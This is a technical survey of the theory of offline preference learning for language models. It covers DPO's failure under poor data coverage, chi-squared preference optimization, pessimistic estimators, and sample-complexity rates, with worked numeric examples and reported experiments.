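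The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, which bounds the average of a product by the product of the two root-mean-squares. Comparisons reveal only reward differences, so Huang and colleagues state the bound for the difference in reward between a response from π and one from the reference. The proof is the same because only the response from π comes from a new distribution.

For the best policy at β = 0.5, Γ is 4.03. If C is overrated by 1, the bound on the average error is 0.63 and the actual average is 0.61. For the policy trained on the wrong rewards, Γ is 8.50, the bound is 0.922 and the actual average is 0.921. Training on the wrong rewards moved the policy towards a rare response, which roughly doubled Γ and so raised the bound.

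We can also bound the loss on the objective. If r + e were the true reward, π̂ would score at least as well as π⋆. Switching to the true reward lowers each policy's score by its average e. The shortfall of π̂ is therefore at most the average of e under π̂ minus its average under π⋆, which is at most

(√Γ(π̂) + √Γ(π⋆)) · ε.

In the example, the bound is 1.56, more than ten times the actual loss of 0.125. It shows which quantities affect the loss but is a poor estimate of its size.

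### Covering one policy or all of them

We don't know Γ(π̂) before training, so a guarantee made then has to use the largest Γ of any policy the learner might return, which is called all-policy coverage. A guarantee based on single-policy coverage uses only the Γ of one comparison policy we choose. If the data cover some good policy well, a learner with this second guarantee does almost as well as that policy, even if the data cover other policies badly. It also can't end up much worse than the reference, which always has Γ = 1.

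Huang and colleagues show with an example that DPO lacks this protection. With a dataset of 100 comparisons, the reference policy gives a decent response half the time, a worthless one 49% of the time, and each of two rare responses 0.5% of the time. The decent response has reward 0.5. The learner knows that one rare response has reward 1 and the other 0, but not which is which. There is a 13% chance that neither appears among the 200 sampled responses, and both possibilities then fit the data equally well.

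If the learner guesses wrong, DPO at β = 0.1 gives the bad rare response 60% of the time. The resulting policy has an average reward of 0.20, compared with 0.255 for the reference and 0.5 for always giving the decent response. The policy that always gives the decent response has Γ = 2, so the data cover it well, but DPO's policy has Γ = 71. A larger β would reduce this loss but would also keep the policy close to a reference that gives a worthless response half the time.

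Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, find the same division in reinforcement learning from stored responses with known rewards. Their error bound requires all-policy coverage when the update compares each response's penalised reward with the average for its prompt. Shifting that average by a constant makes the learner more cautious where data are sparse, and the bound then requires only single-policy coverage.

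### Responses the reference never gives

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, construct an extreme case. There are three responses, and the reference gives y₁ and y₂ but never y₃. Suppose DPO's implicit rewards, with the true normaliser added back, are too low by ε for both y₁ and y₂. Then

π(y₁) = π⋆(y₁)·exp(−ε/β) and π(y₂) = π⋆(y₂)·exp(−ε/β).

These two probabilities add up to exp(−ε/β), so y₃ receives the remaining 1 − exp(−ε/β). For ε = 0.1, this is 10% at β = 1 and 63% at β = 0.1. The KL divergence from the reference is infinite whenever y₃ has any probability, so the penalised objective is minus infinity for every positive ε. The DPO loss does not reflect this, because the two errors are equal and cancel, so the predicted choice between y₁ and y₂ is exactly right.

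The construction favors DPO because it assumes that the learner gets the level of the rewards nearly right, even though comparisons determine only the differences between them. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO, whose squared loss fixes the odds between y₁ and y₂ but not the probability of y₃.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain how a method derived from a KL penalty can end up with an infinite KL divergence. They expand the DPO loss around the reference policy, which gives a penalty proportional to ρ², where ρ is the difference between the log density ratios of the two responses in a pair. If both responses come from the current policy, this term has the same gradient as the KL penalty, up to a constant. If they come from the reference, the average of ½ρ² is instead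 the variance of log w under the reference. The construction lowers π⋆'s probabilities of y₁ and y₂ by the same factor, which leaves this variance unchanged however much probability moves to y₃.

Reinforcement learning with a reward model avoids the problem by drawing new responses from the current policy and computing the KL penalty on them. If the policy starts to produce y₃, the samples will include it, with an infinite penalty. Song and colleagues also assume that the estimated reward r̂ stays between −R′ and R′, which practitioners can ensure by clipping. The log density ratio of the resulting policy is r̂/β − log Z, and log Z is at least the average of r̂/β under the reference because the logarithm is concave. The KL divergence is therefore at most the average of r̂/β under the policy minus its average under the reference, which is at most 2R′/β.

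This lets Song and colleagues bound the loss using only policies within that distance of the reference, whereas their bound for DPO uses the largest density ratio of any policy. They acknowledge that the gap between the two requirements may be smaller than it sounds, because a small KL divergence still permits enormous ratios. If a policy gives a response with probability 0.01 and the reference gives it with probability 10⁻⁴⁰, the ratio is 10³⁸, but the response can add less than 0.9 to the KL divergence.

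### How far does this apply to real models?

Language models give every token some probability, so every response has a positive reference probability unless the sampling method excludes it. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a unique optimum when both the reference policy and the distribution of compared responses give every response positive probability. Under those conditions, the ambiguity about y₃ disappears with unlimited data.

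A second construction by Song and colleagues shows that a very small reference probability can be almost as bad as zero. Suppose the reference policy gives some response once in 10,000 draws, and the learner overrates its reward by 10 while getting everything else right. Then ε is only 0.1. If all the true rewards are zero, the learned policy at β = 1 gives this response 69% of the time. There is an 82% chance that the response never appears in a dataset of 1,000 pairs.

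Generalisation can extend coverage beyond the responses in the data. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses described by 16 shared features, with 10,000 comparisons among only 50 of the responses. The best response was not among the 50, but DPO still raised its probability. In another simulation, with 500 responses and no shared features, DPO raised the average probability of the responses missing from the data, although the data contained no information about their quality. A large network presumably falls somewhere between these cases, but nobody has a reliable way to measure where.

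DPO can also fail under full coverage if the policy class is too small. Song and colleagues prove that DPO succeeds when all density ratios are bounded and its implicit rewards are accurate on the data. Gopalan and colleagues point out that DPO fails on their counterexample even though the ratios are bounded. The model in that example can't represent accurate rewards, so the theorem's second condition doesn't hold.

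Nguyen and colleagues are more sceptical that coverage is the explanation. They cite 2024 experiments in which neither coverage nor data quality convincingly explained the advantage of online training, and they attribute that advantage to the weak penalty instead. The two explanations are hard to separate, because most of the harm from the missing penalty occurs on responses that the data don't cover.

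### Measured overoptimization

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) made the most detailed measurements of DPO-type training in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC (a method with a hinge loss), each at seven values of β. The models' win rate against the dataset's summaries, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference policy grew. With weak KL penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best after only a quarter of a pass through the data.

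A formula from earlier work on reward models fitted these curves well:

win rate ≈ d·(a − b·log d), with d = √KL,

where a and b are fitted constants. It peaks at log d = a/b − 1. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data support a hump without settling its exact shape. The smallest model drifted furthest and declined soonest, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

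Rafailov and colleagues also checked how often the implicit reward ranked the stored pairs correctly. Within each model size, this accuracy had no clear relation to the win rate. We would expect this from the transfer bound, because accuracy on stored pairs is an average over the data, while the win rate depends on the responses the policy now gives.

Song and colleagues tested their explanation more directly with hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss. HyPO computes this penalty on new unlabelled samples from the current policy. The table shows results on the same summarisation task, with GPT-4 as judge.

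| Model | Method | Win rate (%) | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4 | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5 | 49.0 |

The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so DPO moved the smaller model by at least 0.85 per token on average. HyPO needed no new labels, which suggests that part of DPO's loss of quality came from poor control of the divergence rather than from missing judgements. HyPO still did worse than reinforcement learning with a reward model, and Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better. With Llama 3 8B, HyPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO, but in that test HyPO had an extra penalty on length and took 18 hours to train instead of 3.

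Nguyen and colleagues try to get the same control without new samples. They multiply each pair's DPO loss by the density ratios of both responses, so that stored pairs approximate pairs from the current policy, and they cap the product to limit its variance. In a problem with four possible responses, the gradient of DPO's built-in penalty could point away from the KL gradient at small β, while the gradient of the weighted penalty stayed closely aligned with it. On language models, the weighting reduced overoptimization most when β was small. Part of the benefit may come from slower training, because the weights shrink as the policy moves away from the stored responses.

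Later work has found the same pattern. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes humped curves as common among DPO-type methods, and its method of adjusting the penalty reached a higher peak than DPO. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), DPO improved steadily over repeated rounds and outperformed offline DPO when each round used responses from the current policy. New responses extend the data to cover what the current policy produces, but they need new labels.

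Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied explicit reweighting. They drew 8,192 reference responses to each of 128 prompts, weighted them using small reward models, and scored the results with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement. In their theory, rewards are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, so a policy with KL divergence K can gain at most σ√(2K) in true reward. The number of comparisons sets a second limit on the gain, which the experiments supported.

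For a dataset the size of Song and colleagues' (92,900 comparisons), the two ceilings meet at a KL divergence of about 12. DPO's divergences of 45 and 69 are far above that. The theory doesn't account for generalisation between responses, so 12 isn't a reliable limit for a real model, but the comparison suggests that much of DPO's movement away from the reference brought no improvement.

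## Can a stronger penalty contain the errors?

Adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty limits the density ratios, which limits the damage that one overestimated reward can do. Huang and colleagues built a training method on this idea and proved that the data need to cover only one good policy well. The proof relies on assumptions that many real datasets violate. In their experiments, the method protected against badly chosen settings but barely raised the best score.

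### Chi-squared preference optimization

DPO infers a reward of β·log w from a density ratio w. Under the combined chi-squared and KL penalty, the implicit reward is β·(w + log w) instead, and chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) puts this expression into the DPO loss. If w₊ and w₋ are the ratios of the preferred and dispreferred responses, the margin is

m = β·(w₊ + log w₊) − β·(w₋ + log w₋),

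and the loss is still −log σ(m). χPO also clips m to between −2R and 2R, where R is the range of the true rewards. True reward differences never exceed R, so clipping affects only margins that are certainly wrong.

If β = 0.1 and the preferred response needs a margin of 1 over a response with a ratio of 1, DPO requires the log of the preferred response's ratio to be 10, which means a ratio of about 22,000. χPO instead requires the ratio plus its log to be 11, which a ratio of only about 8.8 achieves.

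The chi-squared divergence also bounds how much the error in a reward estimate can grow away from the data. By the transfer bound, an error of ε on the reference policy's responses becomes at most √Γ·ε under another policy, where Γ is one plus twice the chi-squared divergence. Under a chi-squared penalty, a policy far from the reference scores well only if its estimated reward is high enough to make up for the possible error. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning call this caution pessimism.

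### The same wrong reward under DPO and χPO

We saw DPO fail on an example by Huang and colleagues with two rare responses. In the example's general form, the reference policy produces each with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. The learner considers two reward functions that differ only in which rare response has reward 1 and which has 0. If neither rare response appears in the data, both functions fit the data equally well.

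Suppose the learner picks the wrong function. The table shows what each method then returns with n = 100 and β = 0.1.

| Response | True reward | Estimated reward | Reference | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.402 | 0.934 |
| Good rare | 1 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Bad rare | 0 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.596 | 0.029 |
| Worthless | 0 | 0 | 0.490 | 0.003 | 0.037 |
| Average true reward | – | – | 0.255 | 0.201 | 0.467 |

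The two methods use the same wrong rewards and differ only in how they turn those rewards into a policy. DPO lowers the probability of the decent response, which is the best one in the data. DPO's policy has Γ = 71, compared with 1.9 for χPO's. DPO's policy has a chi-squared divergence of 35 but a KL divergence of only 2.7, so the KL penalty does little to discourage it.

The next table varies β.

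| β | DPO, bad rare response | DPO, average reward | χPO, bad rare response | χPO, average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.995 | 0.002 | 0.051 | 0.474 |
| 0.1 | 0.596 | 0.201 | 0.029 | 0.467 |
| 0.22 | 0.081 | 0.418 | 0.015 | 0.382 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.362 | 0.009 | 0.314 |

DPO does quite well at β = 0.22, so this example alone doesn't show that every β fails. Huang and colleagues prove that DPO falls short of the decent response by a constant amount when β is at most 1/(2·log n), which is 0.11 here. At twice that value, the shortfall is only about 1/√n.

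Their full proof adds a second, equally common prompt where the rewards differ less. The reference policy again gives a decent response half the time, but that response has a reward of only log 2/(2·log n), or 0.075 when n = 100, and every other response has reward 0. Both prompts share the same β, and a β large enough to limit the damage on the first is too large for the second, where DPO then gives the decent response at most two-thirds of the time.

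With 100 comparisons spread over the two prompts, the data have a 37% chance of containing neither rare response to the first prompt. If the learner then picks the wrong function, DPO at its best β falls 0.057 short of always giving the decent response, and χPO at its best β falls 0.024 short. With a million comparisons, the shortfall is 0.0057 for DPO and 0.00003 for χPO. As the number of comparisons n grows, DPO's shortfall can't shrink faster than 1/log n in this construction, while χPO's shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

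### The theorem and its proof

The theorem assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the reference policy generated both responses in every pair. The policy class must contain the best policy under the combined penalty at the chosen β. For every policy in the class, the implicit rewards of any two responses to a prompt must differ by at most some V. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, χPO's policy π̂ satisfies

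average reward of π − average reward of π̂ ≲ V·e^(2R)·√(Γ(π)·ℓ/n) + β·Γ(π) + V²·e^(4R)·ℓ/(β·n)

for every comparison policy π at once. Here ℓ = log(|Π|/δ), |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and ≲ leaves out constant factors. Only Γ(π) appears, so single-policy coverage is enough.

The proof uses the fact that every policy is the best one for its own implicit reward. On an objective with χPO's implicit reward and the combined penalty, π̂ therefore scores at least as well as π. Rearranging this inequality gives

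shortfall ≤ [reward error under π + β·penalty(π)] + [reward error under π̂ − β·penalty(π̂)].

The first bracket is mostly the bias from penalising a good policy for its distance from the reference. The transfer bound limits the reward error to √Γ(π)·ε, and the penalty is at most 3·(Γ(π) − 1)/2.

The second bracket measures overoptimization. It is at most

√Γ(π̂)·ε − β·(Γ(π̂) − 1)/2.

The error grows with the square root of Γ(π̂), but the penalty grows in proportion to Γ(π̂), so the error minus the penalty never exceeds ε²/(2β) + β/2, whatever policy χPO returns. This step removes the need for all-policy coverage. It wouldn't work with KL alone, because KL can stay small while Γ becomes huge.

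Raising β increases the bias and reduces the ε²/(2β) term. The two balance when β is about ε/√Γ(π), and the whole bound is then proportional to √Γ(π)·ε. With clipping, the data determine only the clipped margins, so extending the result to unclipped rewards makes the bound depend on V.

The published proof wrongly assumes that the KL divergence is never larger than the chi-squared divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026), which reuses the combined penalty, contains the same mistake. For the policy that always gives the decent response, KL is 0.69 and chi-squared is 0.5. KL is never more than twice the chi-squared divergence, so correcting the mistake changes only the constants.

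### What the guarantee costs

The number of comparisons needed grows at least as fast as e^(4R). When one response is much better than another, people almost always choose it, so it is hard to estimate the size of the gap from their choices. A reward difference of 5 gives a preference probability of 99.3%, and a difference of 6 gives 99.8%. Raising the reward range R from 1 to 5 multiplies e^(4R) by almost nine million. Even with R = 1, V = 2, Γ = 2, δ = 0.05 and a class of two policies, the bound, with its published constants, falls below 1 only with more than seven million comparisons. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing what the error depends on than for predicting its size.

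The best β depends on Γ(π), so choosing it requires knowing which policy to compare against, and that requires knowing which policies are good. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose this β from the data. Setting β proportional to ε avoids the problem, but the bound then grows with Γ(π) instead of its square root. For a comparison policy with Γ = 100, we would need 100 times as many preference comparisons to guarantee the same accuracy.

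The policy class must also contain the new optimum, which differs from the KL optimum and changes with β. The theorem doesn't cover a network that can only approximate that optimum. The bound V is also a problem for long text. If every token of a 500-token response becomes 3% more probable, the response's probability ratio rises to about 2.6 million, and its implicit reward at β = 0.05 is about 130,000.

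Huang and colleagues offer a second method that avoids V. It fits an explicit reward model with a limited range, then trains the policy by reinforcement learning with a smoothed penalty, the average under π of π/(π_ref + ηπ). For any positive η, this average can't exceed 1/η, so a few extreme ratios can't dominate it. The method needs extra prompts but no extra human judgements.

### Experiments with summaries

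Huang and colleagues trained Pythia 1B on 92,900 comparisons of Reddit summaries. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' summaries with the dataset's own on 512 prompts. The table shows win rates in percent, with standard errors over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
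| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

DPO and χPO are indistinguishable after one pass at β = 0.05, the usual setting for DPO. χPO does better when training is longer or the penalty is weaker. This is valuable in offline work, where nobody collects new judgements to show when to stop training. But χPO still overoptimized somewhat, losing 8 points between the second and fourth passes at β = 0.05.

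Comparing the methods at equal β also favours χPO, because its combined penalty is stronger than KL alone, and its policy stayed much closer to the reference than DPO's did. A DPO run with a larger β, chosen to match χPO's divergence from the reference, would show how much of the gain comes from the penalty's shape and how much from its strength.

The experiments mostly didn't use the method in the theorem. Raw ratios sometimes made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues replaced w with w^α, trying α = 1/4 and α = 1, and also tried two weights for the KL term. They ran no such search for DPO. The listed settings suggest that only the two-pass run at β = 0.05 used w itself and the other five results used its fourth root. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the largest possible ratio is 21 with w and about 194,000 with its fourth root, compared with 485 million under KL. Huang and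 colleagues expect the fourth root to have a similar guarantee with a slower rate, but don't write out the proof.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) tests chi-squared more fairly by tuning the strength of each penalty separately. Across five reinforcement learning environments where the policy trained on a flawed reward, chi-squared often led to a higher true reward than KL. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* points out that the choice matters less when the policy stays near the reference, because the two divergences are then similar. Song and colleagues' DPO models had moved much further from the reference than that.

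### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) propose a simpler remedy, adding an ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss to the DPO loss. They illustrate it with three responses, a, b and c, whose rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The dataset has one comparison, in which a beat b. DPO's loss is lowest when b has probability zero, no matter how the remaining probability is split between a and c, so a policy trained with DPO alone may give c half the time. The fine-tuning term favors a high probability for a, so a policy trained with both terms always gives a.

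The general argument starts from a cautious objective. For each policy π, take the reward function that minimises

η·[average reward of π − average reward of a baseline policy − β·KL(π‖π_ref)] + loss on the comparisons,

and then choose the policy for which this minimum is highest. When several reward functions fit the data about equally well, the objective judges each policy by one that makes it look bad.

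This is hard to compute for a language model because each candidate policy needs its own worst reward. Suppose we can exchange the order, first finding the best policy for each reward function and then choosing the reward function with the lowest result. The best policy scores β·log Z on the penalised objective. Subtracting the baseline's reward leaves the average of β·log Z − r over baseline responses, which equals the average of −β·log(π/π_ref). The reference term is constant, so the loss becomes

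DPO loss + η·β·(average of −log π(y|x) over baseline responses).

In the experiments, the baseline responses are the preferred responses in the dataset.

Liu and colleagues prove that the cautious objective's shortfall shrinks like 1/√n if the data cover the comparison policy, even if they cover other policies badly. To justify the exchange needed to extend this result to the simpler loss, they assume that for any mixture of two reward functions, the class contains a function that gives at least as low an objective for every policy. A convex class meets this condition because it contains the mixture itself. Neural networks of a fixed size generally don't, because the average of two networks is usually not another network of that size.

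In Huang and colleagues' two-prompt example, the learner can still pick the wrong policy after the supervised loss is added. The two candidate policies differ only in which rare response they favour, and the reference policy gives both rare responses the same probability. The supervised loss is therefore the same for both candidates, whatever its weight. This also holds if the baseline consists of the dataset's preferred responses, since none of them is a rare response to the first prompt.

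Adding the average of the two reward functions to the class would fix the problem. The average gives both rare responses an estimated reward of 0.5 on the first prompt. It fits the data equally well, but its policy gives the decent response a higher probability, so the supervised loss favours it. At n = 100 and β = 0.1, that policy gives the decent response 97% of the time, with an average reward of 0.497. The supervised loss works by selecting a cautious reward function when the class contains one, while χPO limits the harm from an incautious one.

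Large networks may come close to containing such averages, so the counterexample doesn't show that the supervised loss fails on them. Liu and colleagues tested the loss on two 7-billion-parameter models, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma. With GPT-4 as judge, the models trained with the added loss won 56% (Mistral) and 54% (Gemma) of comparisons with plain DPO on 150 held-out prompts. The standard error is about 4 points, so neither result is clearly different from 50%. Length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for the Mistral model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the Gemma model.

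### When another model wrote the responses

Both guarantees depend on knowing something about the source of the compared responses. χPO penalises distance from the reference policy, but this distance measures coverage only if that policy generated the data. The supervised loss needs a baseline that the data cover. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that UltraFeedback breaks χPO's assumption, because its responses came from many models, including GPT-4.

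Pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization (PEPO) divides the comparisons into groups and trains a separate model on each with a cautious version of DPO. It adjusts the models' probabilities to a common scale and scores each response by the lowest one, so a response is likely only if its adjusted probability is high under every model. The table shows each method's win rate against the initial model on AlpacaEval 2, in percent, after training on UltraFeedback, at the method's best epoch.

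| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1 | 70.7 | 69.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2 | 82.8 | 72.4 |

χPO still improved both models a great deal, so losing the guarantee didn't make it useless. PEPO did better, but its own guarantee says little about text. The theorem covers only finite tables of prompts and responses, and its error bound grows with the number of possible responses. For a single prompt with 10^112 possible responses, it would also require about 1,800 models, whereas the best results came from two or three. On the other hand, Barla and colleagues need a number of comparisons proportional to e^R instead of e^(4R). The steeper growth in χPO's bound is therefore not a basic limit of preference data, although they cite a conjecture that some exponential dependence is unavoidable offline.

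### Preferences that no reward explains

Without a reward, we can instead define a good policy as the minimax winner, the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. For example, when preferences form a cycle among three responses, giving each response a third of the time guarantees at least an even result against any opponent.

Huang and colleagues prove that no offline method can reliably find a minimax winner just because the data cover one. Their construction has four responses, D, E, F and G, and the reference policy never gives G. Let it give the other three equally often. People are indifferent between D, E and F, so every comparison in the data is a coin flip. Two possibilities remain for G:

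- G always beats E, always loses to F and ties with D. Always giving D is then a minimax winner.
- G always beats D and F and ties with E. Always giving E is then a minimax winner.

In both cases, the data cover a minimax winner with a density ratio of only 3. But the data look the same in both cases, and a policy that is safe in one can lose every comparison in the other. The best compromise is to choose E half the time and F and G a quarter of the time each. Even then, some opponent wins 62.5% of the time. The published theorem gives a looser limit, equivalent to an opponent that wins about 53% of the time on average. More comparisons from the same reference policy wouldn't help.

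A reward prevents this problem because it makes the comparison between two policies independent of all other responses. If the data show that D is better than E, learning more about G cannot change that. Under general preferences, a policy's quality depends on its strongest opponent, which may be missing from the data.

Huang and colleagues therefore require more coverage in a version of χPO for general preferences. The algorithm first estimates how often each response beats another. In each round, it treats a response's estimated win rate against the current policy as a reward and updates the policy under the combined penalty. The final policy is an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds. The guarantee is useful if some well-covered opponent does almost as well against this mixture as the strongest opponent. The data must cover both a good policy and a strong opponent, but they need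 not cover every policy.

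## How many comparisons are needed?

The number of comparisons needed depends on whether we measure a policy by its average reward or by the KL-penalised objective. Let ε now be the largest shortfall we will accept. Errors in rewards estimated from n comparisons typically shrink like 1/√n. The average reward changes in proportion to these errors, so the number of comparisons needed to get within ε grows as 1/ε². The KL-penalised objective falls with the square of the errors, so the number can grow as only 1/ε. Making ε ten times smaller then takes ten times as many comparisons instead of a hundred.

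### Both measures in one example

Suppose the reference policy in the running example draws both responses in each pair, people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, and we fit the rewards by maximum likelihood. In large samples, the information a comparison provides about the difference d between two responses' rewards is σ(d)·σ(−d). This is 0.197 for A and B or for B and C, but 0.105 for A and C, because a more predictable choice provides less information. We add up the information from all the pairs to find the uncertainty in each reward difference, then use the small-error approximations to convert these uncertainties into losses.

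At β = 1, the expected loss on the penalised objective is about 5.0/n. The average reward is typically 1.8/√n above or below that of π⋆.

| Accepted shortfall ε | Comparisons, penalised objective | Comparisons, average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 500 | 33,000 |
| 0.001 | 5,000 | 3.3 million |

These counts include the 42% of pairs in which both draws are the same response.

The faster rate doesn't make the policy any better. With 500 comparisons, the average reward is typically off by 0.08, even though the objective is within 0.01 of its maximum.

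### Covering one policy is enough

To prove a guarantee, we also need to handle large errors. Let e be the error in the estimated reward, and let π_s be the best policy for the reward r + s·e, so that π₀ is π⋆ and π₁ is the learned policy. The loss on the penalised objective is exactly

(1/β) · ∫₀¹ s · Var_s(e) ds,

where Var_s is the variance under π_s. The policies between π⋆ and the learned one may favour overrated responses that the data cover badly, so an earlier proof of the 1/ε rate required all-policy coverage.

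In 2025, Zhao and colleagues removed this requirement with a pessimistic estimator, which fits the rewards and then subtracts a larger margin where the data are less informative. With high probability, no reward is overestimated, so e is never positive. Moving s from 0 to 1 shifts probability towards responses with higher e, which now have smaller e². The average of e² is therefore largest under π⋆, and the loss is at most that average divided by 2β.

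For example, if we underrate C by 1 at β = 0.5, its probability falls from 0.612 to 0.176, and the average of e² falls by the same amount. Overrating C by 1 raises both to 0.921. But underrating C lowers the objective by 0.20, compared with 0.125 for overrating it, so pessimism doesn't make every mistake less harmful.

The theorem assumes that the reference policy generated the data, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that a known class of functions contains the true reward. Let w_max be the largest density ratio of π⋆ to the reference. Let log N measure the size of the class, where N is the number of functions needed to approximate every member. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples sufficient for a shortfall of ε is proportional to

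D² · log N / (β·ε).

D² measures how much two candidate reward functions can disagree on π⋆'s responses when they nearly agree on the data. It can be smaller than w_max if the reward class generalises well. The result covers both numerical rewards and Bradley–Terry comparisons. For comparisons, w_max can replace D² if w_max is smaller.

Zhao and colleagues also construct problems in which every method needs at least on the order of w_max·log N/(β·ε) samples once ε is small. In the worst case, coverage of π⋆ is therefore necessary as well as sufficient. For comparisons, this lower bound holds for w_max up to ½·exp(1/(2β)), which is about 74 at β = 0.1.

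Penalties with a strongly convex f, such as chi-squared, need neither pessimism nor a coverage condition. Under chi-squared, a reward error of e changes the density ratio by e/β, apart from a shift shared by all responses to the prompt. If all the weights are positive, the loss is Var(e)/(2β), where the variance is under the reference policy, which generated the data. But this loss is measured on the chi-squared objective, whose best policy stays closer to the reference, so the result doesn't show that a chi-squared penalty gives a higher reward from the same data.

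Restricting rewards to between 0 and 1 hides how the bounds depend on the reward range. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, allow a reward range of R. Their bound for a pessimistic estimator contains a factor of exp(R), for the same reason that χPO's bound grows exponentially with R. They also flip labels at random to protect the privacy of the people who gave them. If each label stays correct with probability α, the number of comparisons needed grows by a factor of 1/(2α − 1)², so flipping 10% of labels requires about 1.6 times as many and flipping 25% requires four times as many. Their lower bound depends on n and the level of privacy in the same way.

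### The optimal rate for bandits

A multi-armed bandit is a problem with a finite list of actions, where learning the reward of one action reveals nothing about the others. In May 2026, Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, found the best possible rate for this case, up to logarithmic factors. With S prompts and A responses to each, the number of samples is proportional to

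S·A·w_max / (ε · max(ε, β)).

The number of samples needed grows as 1/ε when ε is below β, and as 1/ε², the rate without a penalty, when ε is above β. The theorem applies only to numerical rewards between 0 and 1 and to data generated by the reference policy.

The factor A in the lower bound has a different source in each case. When ε is below β, the learner needs accurate reward estimates for all the responses, because the losses from separate errors add up. When ε is above β, the hardest problems have several equally good responses. Finding any one of them is nearly enough, but the best policy under a KL penalty still uses all of them in proportion to their reference probabilities. So if a third of the responses are good and the reference policy is uniform, w_max is at most 3, however many responses there are. More responses still make the problem harder, because each appears less often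 in the data, so the bound needs a separate factor of A.

The pessimistic margin in this setting is √(4·log(2SA/δ)/N_y), where N_y is the number of times response y appears in the data and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With one prompt, three responses and δ = 0.05, a response must appear 20 times before its margin falls below 1, the full range of the rewards.

A 1/ε rate from comparisons is also possible without pessimism. Ji and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of a method that uses the estimated rewards directly, but its bound has a factor of exp(1/β) in place of a coverage coefficient.

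### Forward KL

Also in May 2026, Zhao and colleagues proved the first 1/ε bounds for forward KL with single-policy coverage. Their theorem for a finite table of numerical rewards needs a number of samples proportional to S·A·w_max²/(β·ε). The earlier pessimism argument doesn't carry over, because the loss need not fall steadily along the path from π⋆ to the learned policy. They instead bound the loss directly by

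(2/β) · (average under the reference of (w⋆·e)²),

where w⋆ is the density ratio of the best policy. The ratio appears squared here, but only to the first power in the corresponding bound for reverse KL.

This difference can be large. Suppose the reference probability of response C falls to 0.001 while A and B stay in the ratio 5 to 4. At β = 1, C's density ratio is 4.2 under reverse KL and 281 under forward KL, and the square of 281 is about 79,000. The known lower bound at the fast rate uses a uniform reference policy, so it doesn't show whether the square is necessary. As with reverse KL, the rate returns to 1/ε² when the penalty is weak.

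### Decisions over several steps

So far each response has been a single choice. An agent that acts over several steps also has to learn how its actions change the situation, and that change may be random. The results for this case assume the learner observes a numerical reward at every step, so they don't cover learning from comparisons.

*Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, October 2026) proves a 1/ε rate for Q-learning on tasks with H steps and finite numbers of states and actions. Q-learning updates an estimate of each action's future value from one recorded step at a time. The data must cover the best policy but need not come from the reference policy. Without pessimism, the bound contains exp(H(H+1)/β), which is about 10¹³ for five steps at β = 1. Subtracting a pessimistic margin removes this factor and leaves a bound proportional to H⁷·S·A·c/(β·ε),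 where S is now the number of states, A the number of actions and c the coverage coefficient of the best policy.

A month later, Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, reduced the dependence on H and proved a lower bound. Here H is the effective length of a task that has no fixed end, and K is the number of combinations of state and action. Every method needs at least on the order of

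K·c·H³ / (ε · max(ε, β))

samples on some problems with c of at least 4 and small ε. A pessimistic method matches this, apart from logarithmic factors, when β is at least 1.4·H and the data come from a fixed sampling plan. At that strength, the best policy's probability for each action is at most about twice the reference's. For weaker penalties, the proof generally costs another factor of H.

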